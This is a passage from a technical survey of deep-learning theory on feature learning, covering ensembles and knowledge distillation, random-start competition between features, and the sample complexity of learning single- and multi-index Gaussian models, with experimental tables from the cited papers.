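All four classify every training example correctly. The range for one network is narrow because the random starting weights separately determine which feature it learns for each of many classes, and the effects on accuracy average out. Different seeds therefore give nearly the same accuracy but different errors.

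When the features are equally strong, the second row follows from a short calculation. Each network has a probability of one half of having learned the one feature that a given input shows, so L independent networks all miss it with probability 2^(−L), or about 0.001 for ten networks. The average is correct if at least one network has learned the feature, because the others give almost no output for any class on such an input. If one feature is 19 per cent stronger than the other, ten networks would all miss the weaker one about 4 per cent of the time with 10 neurons per class and about 89 per cent of the time with 1,000.

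The third row concerns knowledge distillation, in which a new network, the student, learns to match the outputs of a trained model, the teacher, on the same training data. This helps because the teacher's outputs reflect traces of other classes in an image, which the labels leave out. For a car image that contains a trace of cat's eyes, an ensemble teacher that has learned all four features gives car and cat scores in the ratio 2 to 0.1. A single network that recognises cats only by their ears gives cat a score of zero. Training on the label "car" would not correct this, because the network already classifies the image correctly. To match the 0.1, however, the student has to learn cat's eyes, and it can do so from the many images that show both features of their own class.

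The distillation loss in the proof makes this signal much stronger. It rescales the teacher's scores so that every class with a feature in the image receives about the same target probability. A student that lacks one of these features then has a large error on many images, and the correlation with the missing feature grows as it would early in ordinary training.

Self-distillation, the last row, uses a single network as the teacher. The proof trains two networks F and G separately, then continues to train F to match G. F keeps the features it has already learned and adds those of G. The two networks learn the same feature for a given class half the time, so F ends up with about three quarters of all the features instead of half, and misclassifies one quarter of the single-view inputs. This calculation assumes that the two features of each class are almost equally strong.

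### Tests on image classifiers and kernel models

Allen-Zhu and Li tested these predictions on ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar photo dataset with 100 classes. For comparison, they also trained linearised ResNets, which are linear functions of features fixed by the random starting weights. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. "Trained jointly" means they added up the outputs of ten networks and trained the sum as one model.

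| Model and data | Single | Ensemble of ten | Ten trained jointly | Distilled from the ensemble | Self-distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 71.66 | 76.85 | 68.88 | 73.74 | 73.14 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 93.65 | 94.97 | 93.12 | 94.59 | 94.21 |
| Linearised ResNet-10, CIFAR-10 | 69.15 | 73.29 | 74.71 | 68.82 | 66.09 |
| Linearised ResNet-10 (wider), CIFAR-100 | 31.90 | 38.32 | 41.47 | 31.38 | 27.64 |

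The joint training column is the most informative. The ensemble and the jointly trained sum have the same number of weights, but the ten parts of the sum share one loss. Once any part learns wheels, the loss derivative falls for all of them, and too little gradient remains for any part to learn headlights. The theory therefore predicts no gain over a single network. The sum did slightly worse than a single network, which the theory does not explain.

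In the linearised models, joint training did better than the ensemble. Ten random starts give these models ten sets of fixed features, and joint training can choose the best weights for all of them together. Distillation fails because a single linearised model has only one of the ten sets. The contrast was less consistent for self-distillation, which improved some of the linearised models by one or two points.

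The ensemble's gain on CIFAR-100 is too large to come from averaging away unlucky training runs. The ensemble gained 5.2 points, while the accuracy of single ResNet-34s had a standard deviation of only 0.43 points.

The distilled ResNet-34 recovered only 40 per cent of that gain, although by the theorem a student can match the ensemble almost exactly. A much wider network, ResNet-28-10, recovered 72 per cent. Allen-Zhu and Li also averaged ten distilled ResNet-34s and reached 75.60 per cent, two points above a single distilled network. Averaging would not have helped if each student had learned every feature, so the students evidently learned some of the missing features but not all.

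As a control, the same researchers trained networks on Gaussian inputs and mixtures of Gaussians, with labels from small hidden networks. Hidden directions can compete in Gaussian data too, but one direction can't substitute for another there the way headlights can substitute for wheels. The best ensemble did not beat the best single network by a full percentage point in any setting. This comparison slightly favors the single networks because it uses the best of ten, which on average lies about 1.5 standard deviations above their mean. With standard deviations of 0.5 to 1 point, this could hide a gain of about one point from ensembling, but not a gain of five points.

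Another experiment tested whether real networks receive redundant information. The researchers froze the early layers of a trained ResNet and used their output, a stack of separate maps called channels, as input for new networks. They gave each new network only an eighth of the channels.

| Frozen part of the network | Input to each new network | Single, % | Ensemble of eight, % |
|---|---|---|---|
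| First block of ResNet-28-4 | all 64 channels | 79.10 | 82.64 |
| First block of ResNet-28-4 | 8 of the channels | 76.88 | 82.24 |
| First two blocks of ResNet-28-2 | all 64 channels | 76.12 | 79.63 |
| First two blocks of ResNet-28-2 | 8 of the channels | 69.21 | 78.20 |
| First two blocks of ResNet-28-2 | 8 averages of 8 channels | 68.85 | 72.90 |

Single networks lost two to seven points, but the ensembles lost at most 1.4 when each network had a different eighth of the channels. When every network received the same averages, the ensemble could not recover the lost information. The channels therefore contain several sets of features that can each identify most images. This supports the assumption about the data, but it does not show that a network with access to all the channels ignores most of them, or that its starting weights determine which ones it uses.

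### Later tests

Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Self-Distillation*, tested the theory's implication that if a student keeps its teacher's features and adds some of its own, a student of that student should learn still more. They trained ResNet-18 and VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 for three rounds of self-distillation, in 12 settings that differed in architecture, image augmentation and the weight on the labels. The first student beat its teacher in 11 of the 12 settings, but the second student was worse than the first in 9. In one typical case, the teacher's accuracy was 95.57 per cent, and the three successive students reached 95.80, 95.58 and 95.62 per cent.

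These changes are small, which limits what they can show. In the theory, the share of missing features halves in each round, so each gain should be half the previous one. After a first gain of 0.23 points, the second should be about 0.12, which is close to the variation between training runs. Allen-Zhu and Li also noted that repeated self-distillation brings only very small further gains. Chance could therefore explain a lack of progress in a few settings, but a fall in 9 of 12 is hard to explain if features accumulate.

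Pham and colleagues also found that an ensemble always did better than a student that learned from it, as in the ResNet-34 results above. They count this against the theory. The result contradicts the exact form of the third theorem, but it fits a weaker version in which students learn only part of what the ensemble learned.

Their alternative explanation is that self-distillation leads to flatter minima, meaning final weights around which the loss rises slowly in every direction. On CIFAR-10, the first student's minimum was flatter than its teacher's, and later rounds brought no consistent change, which fits the accuracies. The explanation does not fit their results on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where the first student was more accurate than its teacher, at 95.94 against 95.23 per cent, but had a sharper minimum by both of their measures. Neither explanation accounts for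 all of their results.

In codistillation, several networks train together, each learning to match the others' predictions. *A Closer Look at Codistillation for Distributed Training* (2020) reports that accuracy improved with up to four networks and fell with eight. When the researchers froze the first block of layers throughout training to force the networks to use different views, accuracy improved consistently as they added networks. Codistillation therefore benefits from multiple views when an experimenter imposes them, but this is weaker evidence that ordinary networks maintain different views on their own.

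*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) describes a method for making two networks rely on different directions in the data. The researchers train one network, find the few directions that dominate its first-layer weights, remove those directions from the data, and train a second network on what remains. The average of these two networks was much more robust to random noise in the inputs than the average of two independently trained networks. Different random seeds alone had evidently left the independently trained networks relying on many of the same directions. In the theory, that would happen if one feature of each class were clearly stronger than the others, since most random starts would then lead to it.

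*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) cites Zhang and Bottou's 2023 comparison of one large network with an ensemble of narrower networks that had the same total number of weights. The two were about equally accurate on data like the training data, but a linear classifier trained for a related task did substantially better with the ensemble's features than with the large network's. The large network had apparently learned enough features for its own task, but fewer than the ensemble.

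The equal accuracy in that comparison seems to conflict with the poor result of joint training. One reason may be that a wide network is a better model than a sum of separate narrow ones. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, a single ResNet-34 with doubled width reached 77.01 per cent on CIFAR-100, slightly more than the ensemble of ten ordinary ResNet-34s. The wider network has roughly four times as many weights as an ordinary one, while the ensemble has ten times as many. Ensembling the wider networks still added 4.5 points, so extra width did not remove the advantage of independent training.

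### How large the starting weights can be

Multiplying all the starting weights by the same number does not change the winning set, which depends only on ratios of starting correlations. It does change how long the winner takes to escape, which is proportional to σ0^(−(q−2)). The proofs still require σ0 to lie between two limits.

The upper limit on σ0 keeps the loss derivatives nearly equal while the features compete. Suppose a two-class network has 1,000 neurons per class, output weights of plus and minus 1 and activation max(0, z)⁴, and an input has one patch that contains a feature of length 1. At the start, the outputs of the two classes differ by a random amount, typically about 317σ0⁴. If σ0 = 0.1, the difference is about 0.03 and every loss derivative is close to one half. If σ0 = 0.3, the difference is about 2.6, and the derivatives are about 0.07 for some inputs and 0.93 for others.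 The growth constants then depend on the random output as well as on the data, and the comparison lemma no longer applies in its simple form.

Larger starting weights also lead to the kernel regime. If all the active neurons in the same network move together to raise the output on a feature by 1, their correlations with that feature must rise by about 1.1σ0 when σ0 = 0.1, but by only 0.04σ0 when σ0 = 0.3. In the second case the network can fit the labels while its neurons barely change direction. It then does not come to rely on a single feature, because thousands of small changes along both features add up. It also loses the protection against background patches that neurons aligned with one feature provide.

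At the lower limit, the starting correlations must stay larger than the cross-terms, the small changes that come from everything except the feature itself. In the multi-view proof, each step can change a neuron's correlation with a noise vector by up to about η/√d through interference from other patches. Escape takes of order k/(ησ0^(q−2)) steps, so the accumulated change may reach k/(σ0^(q−2)√d). For this to stay below σ0,

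√d > k/σ0^(q−1)

Smaller starting weights make the condition harder to satisfy because the correlations are smaller and the interference has more time to accumulate. Ignoring constants and logarithms, d must exceed 10¹⁰ with 100 classes, q = 4 and σ0 = 0.1, and halving σ0 multiplies this minimum by 64. The proof's condition is stricter because it covers the whole training run.

A second cross-term appears after a neuron has learned a feature. A patch that shows some other feature may also contain an amount γ of the learned one. Once the neuron's correlation with the learned feature has reached order 1, its response to that amount is about γ. The proof requires γ to be at most of order σ0/k, which keeps this response well below the starting correlations.

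Allen-Zhu and Li set σ0^(q−2) = 1/k, so σ0 = 1/√k for q = 4. They describe this as the most standard choice in practice. In the patch model of Cao and colleagues, the upper limit on σ0 is far lower because it also shrinks as the width and the number of examples grow.

The number of neurons per class, m, also has a lower and an upper limit. Every feature needs at least one neuron with a positive starting correlation. A given feature has none with probability 2^(−m), so with 20 neurons per class and 200 features, the chance that any feature lacks one is about 0.0002. The theorem requires somewhat more neurons, a power of log k. The upper limit exists because each losing neuron still produces an output of about σ0^q on every feature of another class. With s such features and m neurons, these outputs add up to m·s·σ0^q. This total must stay well below 1, so m must stay well below 1/(sσ0^q), which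 is 5,000 for q = 4, s = 2 and σ0 = 0.1.

### Features learned one at a time

When the starting weights shrink towards zero, the competition becomes a sequence of separate events. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, proved this for a simple model. In a diagonal linear network, each input coordinate has its own chain of weights. With three layers, the output is

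f(x) = a₁b₁c₁x₁ + a₂b₂c₂x₂ + … + a_nb_nc_nx_n

Each coordinate is a candidate feature with coefficient k_i = a_i·b_i·c_i. Neurons in this model cannot turn towards new directions, unlike those in ReLU networks with tiny starting weights, which do so early in training. This makes it possible to study separately which features the network selects and in what order.

The network learns a regression task with squared loss and very small steps. Let v be the sum, over the training examples, of a feature's value times the prediction error, up to a constant factor. While all the coefficients are close to zero, v is constant, and the weights of that feature obey

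da/dt = bc·v, db/dt = ac·v, dc/dt = ab·v

If the three weights start at the same value s·c₀, where s is the overall scale, each obeys dc/dt = v·c² and escapes at time 1/(v·s·c₀). Zhao and colleagues show that the escape time is D/(|v|·s) in general. They call |v| the feature's speed and D its distance. D depends only on the relative sizes of the feature's starting weights. The feature with the shortest escape time appears first.

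The number of layers determines whether the random start still matters as s goes to zero. Suppose feature A has speed 1.1 and starting weights of s, while feature B has speed 1 and starting weights of 1.2s.

- With three layers, A escapes at 0.91/s and B at 0.83/s, so B wins at every scale.
- With two layers, the weights grow exponentially and reach 1 after log(1/s)/1.1 for A and log(1/(1.2s)) for B. A wins whenever s is below about 0.13.

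In the two-layer network, the logarithm becomes so large that a fixed ratio between the starting weights no longer matters, and the network learns the feature with the higher speed. The two cases match the growth equation with q = 3 and q = 2.

After a feature escapes, the network adjusts its coefficient to reduce the error. The time this takes does not depend on s, so it is negligible compared with the wait before the next escape. The adjustment changes the prediction errors and therefore the speeds at which the remaining features grow. These features are already partway to escaping, and they continue from there. When the next one escapes, the network adjusts the coefficients of all the escaped features together. No coefficient can change sign, because its weights would first have to return to size s, which would take as long as an escape.

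An example with the proportions of the multi-view data shows how one feature delays another. The target is x₁ + x₂. Both features are 1 in 80 per cent of the examples, only the first is 1 in another 10 per cent, and only the second is 1 in the remaining 10 per cent. The network has three layers, and the starting weights are 1.2s for the first feature and s for the second. Both features begin with the same speed. In units of the time that the second feature would need to escape alone, the first escapes at 0.83. Its coefficient rises to 1.89 because it also fits part of the target that comes from the second feature. The speed of the second feature then falls to a ninth. The last sixth of its distance therefore takes 1.5 units, and it escapes at 2.33, after which both coefficients settle at 1.

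This network eventually learns both features, unlike the classifier of Allen-Zhu and Li. The prediction error on examples that show only the second feature persists until the network learns that feature, because the model has no noise coordinates it could use to fit them.

The order of selection can also affect the final solution. Zhao and colleagues prove that, among the coefficients that fit the data exactly, the network converges to those with the smallest weighted sum of absolute values, Σ t_i·|k_i|. The weight t_i is the distance of feature i and can differ for positive and negative coefficients. With three or more layers, it therefore depends on the random start. In an example with four features and two data points, equal weights give a solution that uses features 3 and 4, with coefficients 1.43 and −0.20. Halving the weight of feature 1 gives a solution that uses features 1 and 4,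 with coefficients 1.0 and −0.71. Both solutions fit the data exactly but would make different predictions on new inputs.

The theorem holds in the limit of infinitely small step sizes and starting weights. To approximate this limit, Zhao and colleagues started their simulation at a scale of 10^(−60) and used high-precision arithmetic. The coefficients then paused at almost exactly the predicted values. At ordinary scales the waiting times are not much longer than the adjustments, so the growth of successive features overlaps, and the theorem does not determine how much of the sequence remains.

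## Gaussian inputs and the search for a hidden direction

In most of the models so far, the inputs visibly contain the features, and the question is which one a neuron learns first. A second research tradition starts from inputs with no structure at all. Every input x is a list of d independent numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so all directions look alike. Only the label distinguishes one of them:

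y = g(v·x)

In a single-index model, the label is g(v·x), where x is the input, v is a hidden vector of length 1, and g is the link function. In a multi-index model, the label depends on several hidden directions. At random initialization, the cosine between a neuron's weight vector and v is about 1/√d in size, where d is the input dimension, so it is about 0.01 for d = 10,000. The main question is how many examples gradient descent needs to increase this cosine.

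### The information exponent

The answer depends on how the average loss changes with the cosine c between the neuron and v when c is near zero. To work this out, theorists write g as a sum of Hermite polynomials. The first four nonconstant ones are He₁ = z, He₂ = z² − 1, He₃ = z³ − 3z and He₄ = z⁴ − 6z² + 3. For Gaussian inputs, the average of He_j(w·x)·He_k(v·x) is zero when j and k differ, and proportional to c^k when they are equal.

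Suppose a single neuron with weight vector w of length 1 computes g(w·x), and we train it with the squared loss. Its average loss is then

constant − 2·(u₁²·c + u₂²·c² + u₃²·c³ + …)

where u_k measures how much of He_k the link function contains. The information exponent k is the order of the first non-zero term in the bracket. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online Stochastic Gradient Descent on Non-Convex Losses from High-Dimensional Inference*, showed that this number determines how many examples the neuron needs. The table omits constants, and for k of 3 or more also logarithms.

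| Link function | In Hermite polynomials | k | Examples needed | For d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z³ | He₃ + 3He₁ | 1 | d | 10⁴ |
| z² | He₂ + 1 | 2 | d·log d | 9 × 10⁴ |
| z³ − 3z | He₃ | 3 | d² | 10⁸ |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | He₄ | 4 | d³ | 10¹² |

ReLU and sigmoid link functions have k = 1, and the absolute value has k = 2. Subtracting 3z from z³ removes its linear component, which raises the number of examples needed from about 10,000 to about 100 million.

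### Where the sample counts come from

Ben Arous and colleagues analysed online stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes each step on one new example and never uses it again. The number of steps therefore equals the number of examples. After each step the algorithm rescales w to length 1, so the neuron's correlation with v equals the cosine. The slope of the loss near c = 0 is proportional to c^(k−1), which gives, on average,

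c(t+1) ≈ c(t) + (η/d)·A·c(t)^(k−1)

for a constant A. This is the growth equation with the information exponent k in place of the activation exponent q. For k above 2, a neuron that starts at c = 1/√d escapes after about d^(k/2)/η steps.

A larger step size η would shorten the search, but random error limits it. Because each step relies on a single example, it also changes c by a random amount of order η/d. Over T steps these errors add up to about √T·η/d, and they drown the signal if this total exceeds the starting cosine. So η²T can be at most about d. Substituting T = d^(k/2)/η gives a largest safe step size of d^(1−k/2), and therefore

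T = d^(k−1)

For d = 10,000 and k = 3, the step size is 0.01. Each early step raises c by about 10⁻¹⁰ on average and adds a random error of about 10⁻⁶, which is 10,000 times as large. The errors mostly cancel because their signs are random, while the increases accumulate. After 10⁸ steps both total about 0.01, and the neuron can escape.

For k = 2 the growth is exponential, which explains the logarithm. For k = 1 the pull towards v does not depend on c. The proofs also show that with far fewer examples the cosine stays near zero. When k is 3 or more, this lower bound assumes a step size within the noise limit. For larger step sizes that don't shrink with d, the argument rules out success only up to about d^(k/2) examples.

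The theorems assume that the starting cosine is positive. If k is even, a neuron with a negative start turns towards −v, which works equally well. If k is odd and at least 3, its cosine moves towards zero and stalls, as it does for neurons in the patch model that start on the wrong side of the signal.

### Search and descent

Once c reaches a constant such as 0.5, on the order of d examples are enough to bring it close to 1, whatever the information exponent k. Ben Arous and colleagues call this the descent phase, and they call the slow growth before it the search phase. When k is 2 or more, the search phase uses nearly all the data. With d = 10,000 and k = 3, the descent phase uses on the order of 10,000 examples out of 100 million.

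In their simulations in 3,000 dimensions, runs from random starts used 300,000 examples for z² and 90 million for z³ − 3z, and the cosine stayed near zero for most of each run. Runs with different random seeds also took very different paths through this search. When the neuron started at c = 0.5, 1.5 million examples were plenty for both link functions, and all runs closely followed the noise-free curve.

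This analysis assumes that the neuron's activation equals the link function. If it does not, the loss contains the product of their k-th Hermite components in place of u_k², so the neuron is pulled towards v only by orders that both functions contain. A ReLU without a bias has no third-order component, because the average of max(0, z)·(z³ − 3z) is zero. On the target z³ − 3z, such a neuron gets no average pull towards v, however many new examples it is trained on. Products with different signs can also stop a neuron before it fully aligns with v. If the second-order product is positive and the fourth-order one is equally large but negative, the loss is lowest at c = 0.71, and the neuron settles at 45 degrees from v.

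Rescaling w simplifies the proof, but the result does not depend on it. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) proves that SGD without rescaling also needs roughly d^(k−1) steps, and at least order d, to train a two-layer network on a single-index target.

### What one large step achieves

Online SGD takes many tiny steps, but researchers have also studied how much a network can learn from a single gradient step on a large batch. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) proved in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* that when the output starts near zero, the first step adds nearly the same vector to every neuron, multiplied by that neuron's output weight and a constant. This vector is the average of y_i·x_i over the batch. Its mean is u₁v, and its random part has length √(d/n) times the typical size of a label. With a tanh link function and four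 examples per dimension, the vector's cosine with v is about 0.89. If k is 2 or more, u₁ is zero and only the random part remains.

Ba and colleagues then kept the first layer fixed and fitted the output weights on new examples, with the number of examples, the dimension and the number of neurons all growing in proportion. In this setting, fixed random features cannot beat the best linear function of the input. A step that moves each neuron by much less than its own length improves the features, but they still cannot beat it. They can if the step moves each neuron by about its own length, because each neuron's inner product with x then contains a sizeable multiple of v·x, and the multiple differs from neuron to neuron. The activations therefore supply many different nonlinear functions of v·x, which the output weights can combine to build g.

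Wu's *Understanding modern machine learning models through the lens of high-dimensional statistics* summarises the result when both the activation and the link function are erf, an S-shaped function similar to tanh. The error after one large step falls in proportion to d/n, whereas fixed features leave a constant error. That constant is small here because a linear function already explains 91 per cent of erf's variance.

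Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, use one gradient step to find several directions at once, for target polynomials of degree p that depend on r hidden directions. Before training, they subtract the best linear fit from the labels so that the second-order component dominates. They also choose the weight decay to cancel the starting weights exactly. After the step, each ReLU neuron's weight vector is approximately a multiple of Hw(0), where w(0) is its starting weight vector and H is the target's average matrix of second derivatives. The target changes only along the hidden directions, so Hw(0) lies in their span. Different random starts give different directions within that span, and the network then only has to fit its output weights.

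For a random w(0) and one hidden direction, the signal Hw(0) has length of order 1/√d, while the noise in the batch average has length of order √(d/n). The signal is therefore larger only if n, the number of examples, exceeds d². The full theorem requires on the order of d²r + d·r^p examples, whereas kernel methods need d^p. With d = 10,000, r = 2 and p = 4, these are about 2 × 10⁸ and 10¹⁶ examples, respectively. The same first layer can then be reused for any other polynomial in these directions. Refitting the output weights for a new target of degree p takes on the order of r^p examples, regardless of d.

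These savings require H to have rank r, so that it captures every hidden direction. For z³ − 3z, the second derivative is 6z, which averages to zero, so the method fails. Even when the method works, it needs d² examples, far more than the d·log d that online SGD needs for a target with k = 2. Online SGD needs fewer because its gradient signal grows as a neuron aligns with the hidden direction, whereas a single step has to find the whole direction from the weak initial signal.

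### Using the labels in other ways

The requirement of d^(k−1) examples comes from using online SGD on the squared loss, not from the data. *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* (Damian, Nichani and colleagues, 2023) shows that training on a smoothed loss lowers it to d^(k/2). For k = 3 and d = 10,000, this reduces the requirement from 10⁸ examples to 10⁶. The exponent k/2 matches a lower bound for correlational statistical query algorithms, which learn only from averages of the label times some function of the input.

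An algorithm that first transforms the labels can find v from far fewer examples than online SGD. For example, if y = z³ − 3z with z = v·x, then y exceeds 2 only when z exceeds 2, which happens for about 2.3 per cent of inputs. The algorithm can therefore discard all examples with a label below 2 and average the remaining inputs. With 100,000 examples in 10,000 dimensions, about 2,300 remain, and the cosine between their average and v is about 0.75. Online SGD needs a thousand times as many examples.

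The generative exponent is the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can produce. Alex Damian and co-authors introduced it in 2024, according to *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026). For a polynomial link function, the exponent is 2 if the polynomial is even and 1 otherwise. An even function gives v·x and −v·x the same label, so no transformation of the labels can make them correlate linearly with v·x.

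Gradient descent can transform the labels by itself if it sees the same example twice. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, explain this with a mechanism that they call hidden progress. The first step adds to w a multiple of each training input x_i, in proportion to its label y_i. This changes the neuron's inner product with x_i itself by an amount that depends on y_i and does not shrink as d grows, because x_i has a large inner product with itself. The weights may still be nearly perpendicular to v. But at the second step, the slope σ′(w·x_i) depends on the label, so the update

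Σ_i y_i · σ′(w·x_i) · x_i

now weights each input by a nonlinear function of its label. For y = z³ − 3z, the average of y·z is zero, but the average of y³·z is 324. A slope that contains a term in y² turns the factor y into y³, and the update acquires a component along v. In the patch model, the same self-interaction produces noise memorisation. Here it reveals the hidden direction.

Dandi and colleagues prove that with a number of examples proportional to d, two steps on the same batch are enough to align neurons with every direction that some polynomial of the label correlates with linearly. If no transformation of the label reveals any of the hidden directions, no fixed number of steps finds them. They tested single ReLU neurons in 5,000 dimensions with batches of 15,000 examples:

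| Link function | k | New batch at each step | Same batch at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 1 | aligns | aligns |
| He₃ | 3 | does not align | aligns after two steps |
| He₄ | 4 | does not align | does not align |

The middle row somewhat overstates the contrast, because a ReLU has no third-order component. New batches would never have helped that neuron, but a neuron whose activation has a third-order component would eventually have learned the direction. Dandi and colleagues also suggest that ordinary training on real data behaves like reuse even in a single pass, because real data sets contain many similar examples, but they give only an informal argument for this.

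*Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) proves that SGD with reused data can train a two-layer network with a number of examples that depends on the generative exponent instead of the information exponent. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) finds that the learning rate determines which exponent applies. With suitable settings, SGD that reuses its batches learns any polynomial from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors; otherwise it needs as many as the information exponent predicts. The role of the learning rate fits the mechanism, since a small step barely changes a neuron's inner product with its training examples.

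For even targets, the exponent is still 2. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) studies this case with a quadratic activation, for which online SGD needs order d·log d examples. Changing the loss does not remove the logarithm, but training on the full data set at every step can reduce the number of examples. The information exponent also stops being predictive when the inputs are not independent draws from a fixed distribution, as *Interactive Learning of Single-Index Models via Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) points out for problems in which the learner's choices influence the next input.

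### Several hidden directions

With several hidden directions, learning one can make another easier to find. Let z₁ and z₂ be the inner products of x with two perpendicular hidden directions, and take the target z₁ + z₁z₂. The second direction alone has no correlation with the label, so the gradient barely moves a random neuron towards it. The first direction has k = 1, and neurons align with it quickly. An aligned neuron is active mostly where z₁ is positive. There the label rises with z₂, so the gradient now moves the neuron towards the second direction too. Theorists call targets of this kind staircases. In multi-view data, by contrast, learning one feature removes the gradient towards another.

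The leap complexity extends the information exponent to targets that depend on several directions. It is the largest order at which the network has to learn new directions once it knows the earlier ones. It is 1 for z₁ + z₁z₂ and 2 for z₁ + z₁z₂z₃, where the network knows z₁ but has to learn z₂ and z₃ from their product. Dandi and colleagues report that online SGD needs the same number of steps as for a single direction, with the leap complexity in place of the information exponent k. In 10,000 dimensions, a leap of 3 therefore takes about 10⁸ examples, even if the network learned every other direction from 10,000 examples.

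Reusing a batch removes this barrier for many targets, including one with a leap of 3 in simulations. Some symmetric targets are again an exception. In the product z₁z₂z₃, flipping the signs of any two factors leaves the label unchanged, so no function of the label correlates with any single factor. If the target is h(z₁) + h(z₂), where h is an even function plus a linear part, exchanging the two directions leaves the target unchanged. In a constant number of steps, the neurons align with the sum of the two directions but cannot learn them separately.

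#### Sums of many features

*Learning sum of diverse features* (Oko, Song and colleagues, 2024) studies a target that is a sum of M polynomials, each depending on its own hidden direction, where M can grow with the dimension d up to about √d. The directions are nearly perpendicular, and all the polynomials have the same information exponent k above 2. Online SGD needs about M·d^(k−1) examples, and individual neurons come to point along single directions. A kernel method needs d^p examples for polynomials of degree p, which is always more than the network needs because M is below d and k is at most p.

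The theorem also requires enough neurons for some of them to learn the weakest feature. If the strongest feature has R times the leading Hermite coefficient of the weakest, a network learning M features needs a width at least of order M^C, with C = R^(2/(k−2)). This exponent follows from the comparison lemma. To learn the weakest feature, a neuron must start with a correlation to it that is more than R^(1/(k−2)) times its correlation with any other feature. The largest of M random correlations is about √(2·log M) standard deviations, and the chance of exceeding it by that factor is about M^(−C). With 50 features, k = 3 and R = 1.5, about one neuron in 6,600 learns the weakest feature, compared with about one in 50 when all the features are equally strong.

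The analysis avoids most interactions between neurons by training the first layer on the loss −y·f(x), for which each neuron's gradient does not depend on the others, and fitting the output weights afterwards. Oko and colleagues also show that transforming the labels helps less when the number of directions M is large. They prove a lower bound for algorithms that may use any function of the label, and for suitable polynomials this bound can grow as an arbitrarily high power of M·d. Methods that learn a few directions from about d examples therefore do not extend to large M.

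Training can need fewer examples if the target also contains a second-order component. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models* (2024) analyses both components and shows that the number of examples needed then grows only linearly with d. The second-order component first moves the neurons into the space spanned by the P hidden directions. Within that space, a typical neuron's cosine with a given hidden direction is about 1/√P instead of 1/√d, so the higher-order search starts much closer to that direction.

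### Competition at ordinary starting scales

Most of these proofs start from tiny weights or use a loss that decouples the neurons. In *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead start each neuron with a length of about 1, so the network's output affects training from the first step. The target is a sum of the same even function applied along r perpendicular directions, such as |v₁·x| + … + |v_r·x|. They train on the squared loss with weight decay, and each neuron's output is proportional to its squared length. They call the neurons' average squared length the mass.

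The network learns the target in order of its Hermite components. At first the mass grows from 1 to about r, which matches the average of the target, while the neurons keep their directions. The second-order component then moves mass from irrelevant directions into the space of the hidden directions. Finally, the components of order 4 and above separate the individual directions. The neurons that happen to point closest to one of them turn towards it, and then mass moves to these neurons from all the others. Li, Ma and Zhang's cubic growth rate for the same kind of target also comes from the component of order 4.

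The transfers of mass follow a system of two equations. Let p be the mass in the favoured place and q the mass elsewhere. Up to small errors,

dp/dt = p·[−λ + A(1 − p − Bq) + κ(1 − p)]

dq/dt = q·[−λ + A(1 − p − Bq)]

where λ is the strength of weight decay and A, B and κ are positive constants. The term with A keeps the total mass nearly constant, so p can grow only at the expense of q. The ratio q/p shrinks at the relative rate κ(1 − p). This differs from pure amplification with exponent 2, in which two correlations with the same growth constant keep a constant ratio.

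Weight decay speeds up the transfer. Without it, p approaches 1, its advantage κ(1 − p) vanishes, and q falls only in proportion to 1/t. Weight decay keeps p slightly below 1, which preserves a small advantage, so q/p falls exponentially at the rate κλ/(A + κ). For A = 10, κ = 1 and λ = 0.1, this rate is about 0.009 per unit of time. The neurons that lose the competition keep nearly the same direction but shrink, whereas in theories with tiny starting weights they never grow.

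The theorem's conditions are far from practice. The theorem requires at least d³ neurons and slightly more than d³ examples, and its proof modifies gradient flow for a short interval. The number of hidden directions must also lie in a range that is empty when d = 10,000 and nonempty only when d is enormous. In the simulation, ordinary gradient descent went through the same stages with 100 dimensions, 20 hidden directions, 250 neurons and 50,000 examples, which suggests that the mechanism is more general.

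### A phase transition in phase retrieval

The sample-size results so far give powers of d without constants. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) computes the constant for a two-layer network that takes full-batch gradient steps on n = δd examples. Its main example is phase retrieval, where y = (v·x)². Because this target is even, a neuron's cosine with v stays close to zero in high dimensions after any fixed number of steps, while the neuron starts to overfit the training examples.

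The next stage of training depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If it has a negative eigenvalue, the loss curves downwards along the corresponding eigenvector, and any small component of the weights in that direction grows exponentially. Montanari and Wang prove that, above a critical value of δ, the Hessian along the training path develops a negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector has a constant overlap with the hidden direction. The weights' overlap with the hidden direction then grows from 1/√d to a constant in on the order of log d steps. Below the critical value, no eigenvector near the bottom of the spectrum has a constant overlap with the hidden direction.

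| Method for phase retrieval | Examples per dimension needed |
|---|---|
| Best possible algorithm | 0.5 |
| One neuron, activation close to z² near zero | about 3.6 |
| One neuron, GeLU activation | about 6.0 |

In simulations with 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions and 60 runs per setting, the success rate rose sharply near the predicted values. In 10,000 dimensions, the GeLU neuron would thus need about 60,000 examples, while 5,000 are enough for the best algorithm. Part of the gap comes from the random start, since starting the same neuron from the output of an optimal spectral method, which computes the main eigenvector of a weighted data matrix, reduced the number of examples needed about fivefold.

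Early training makes v harder to find. At the random start, the Hessian of the GeLU neuron would reveal v with about 4.35 examples per dimension. After ten steps this threshold rises to 5.85, and it levels off at about 6.05. The first steps fit the training data without finding v, which makes the Hessian less informative.

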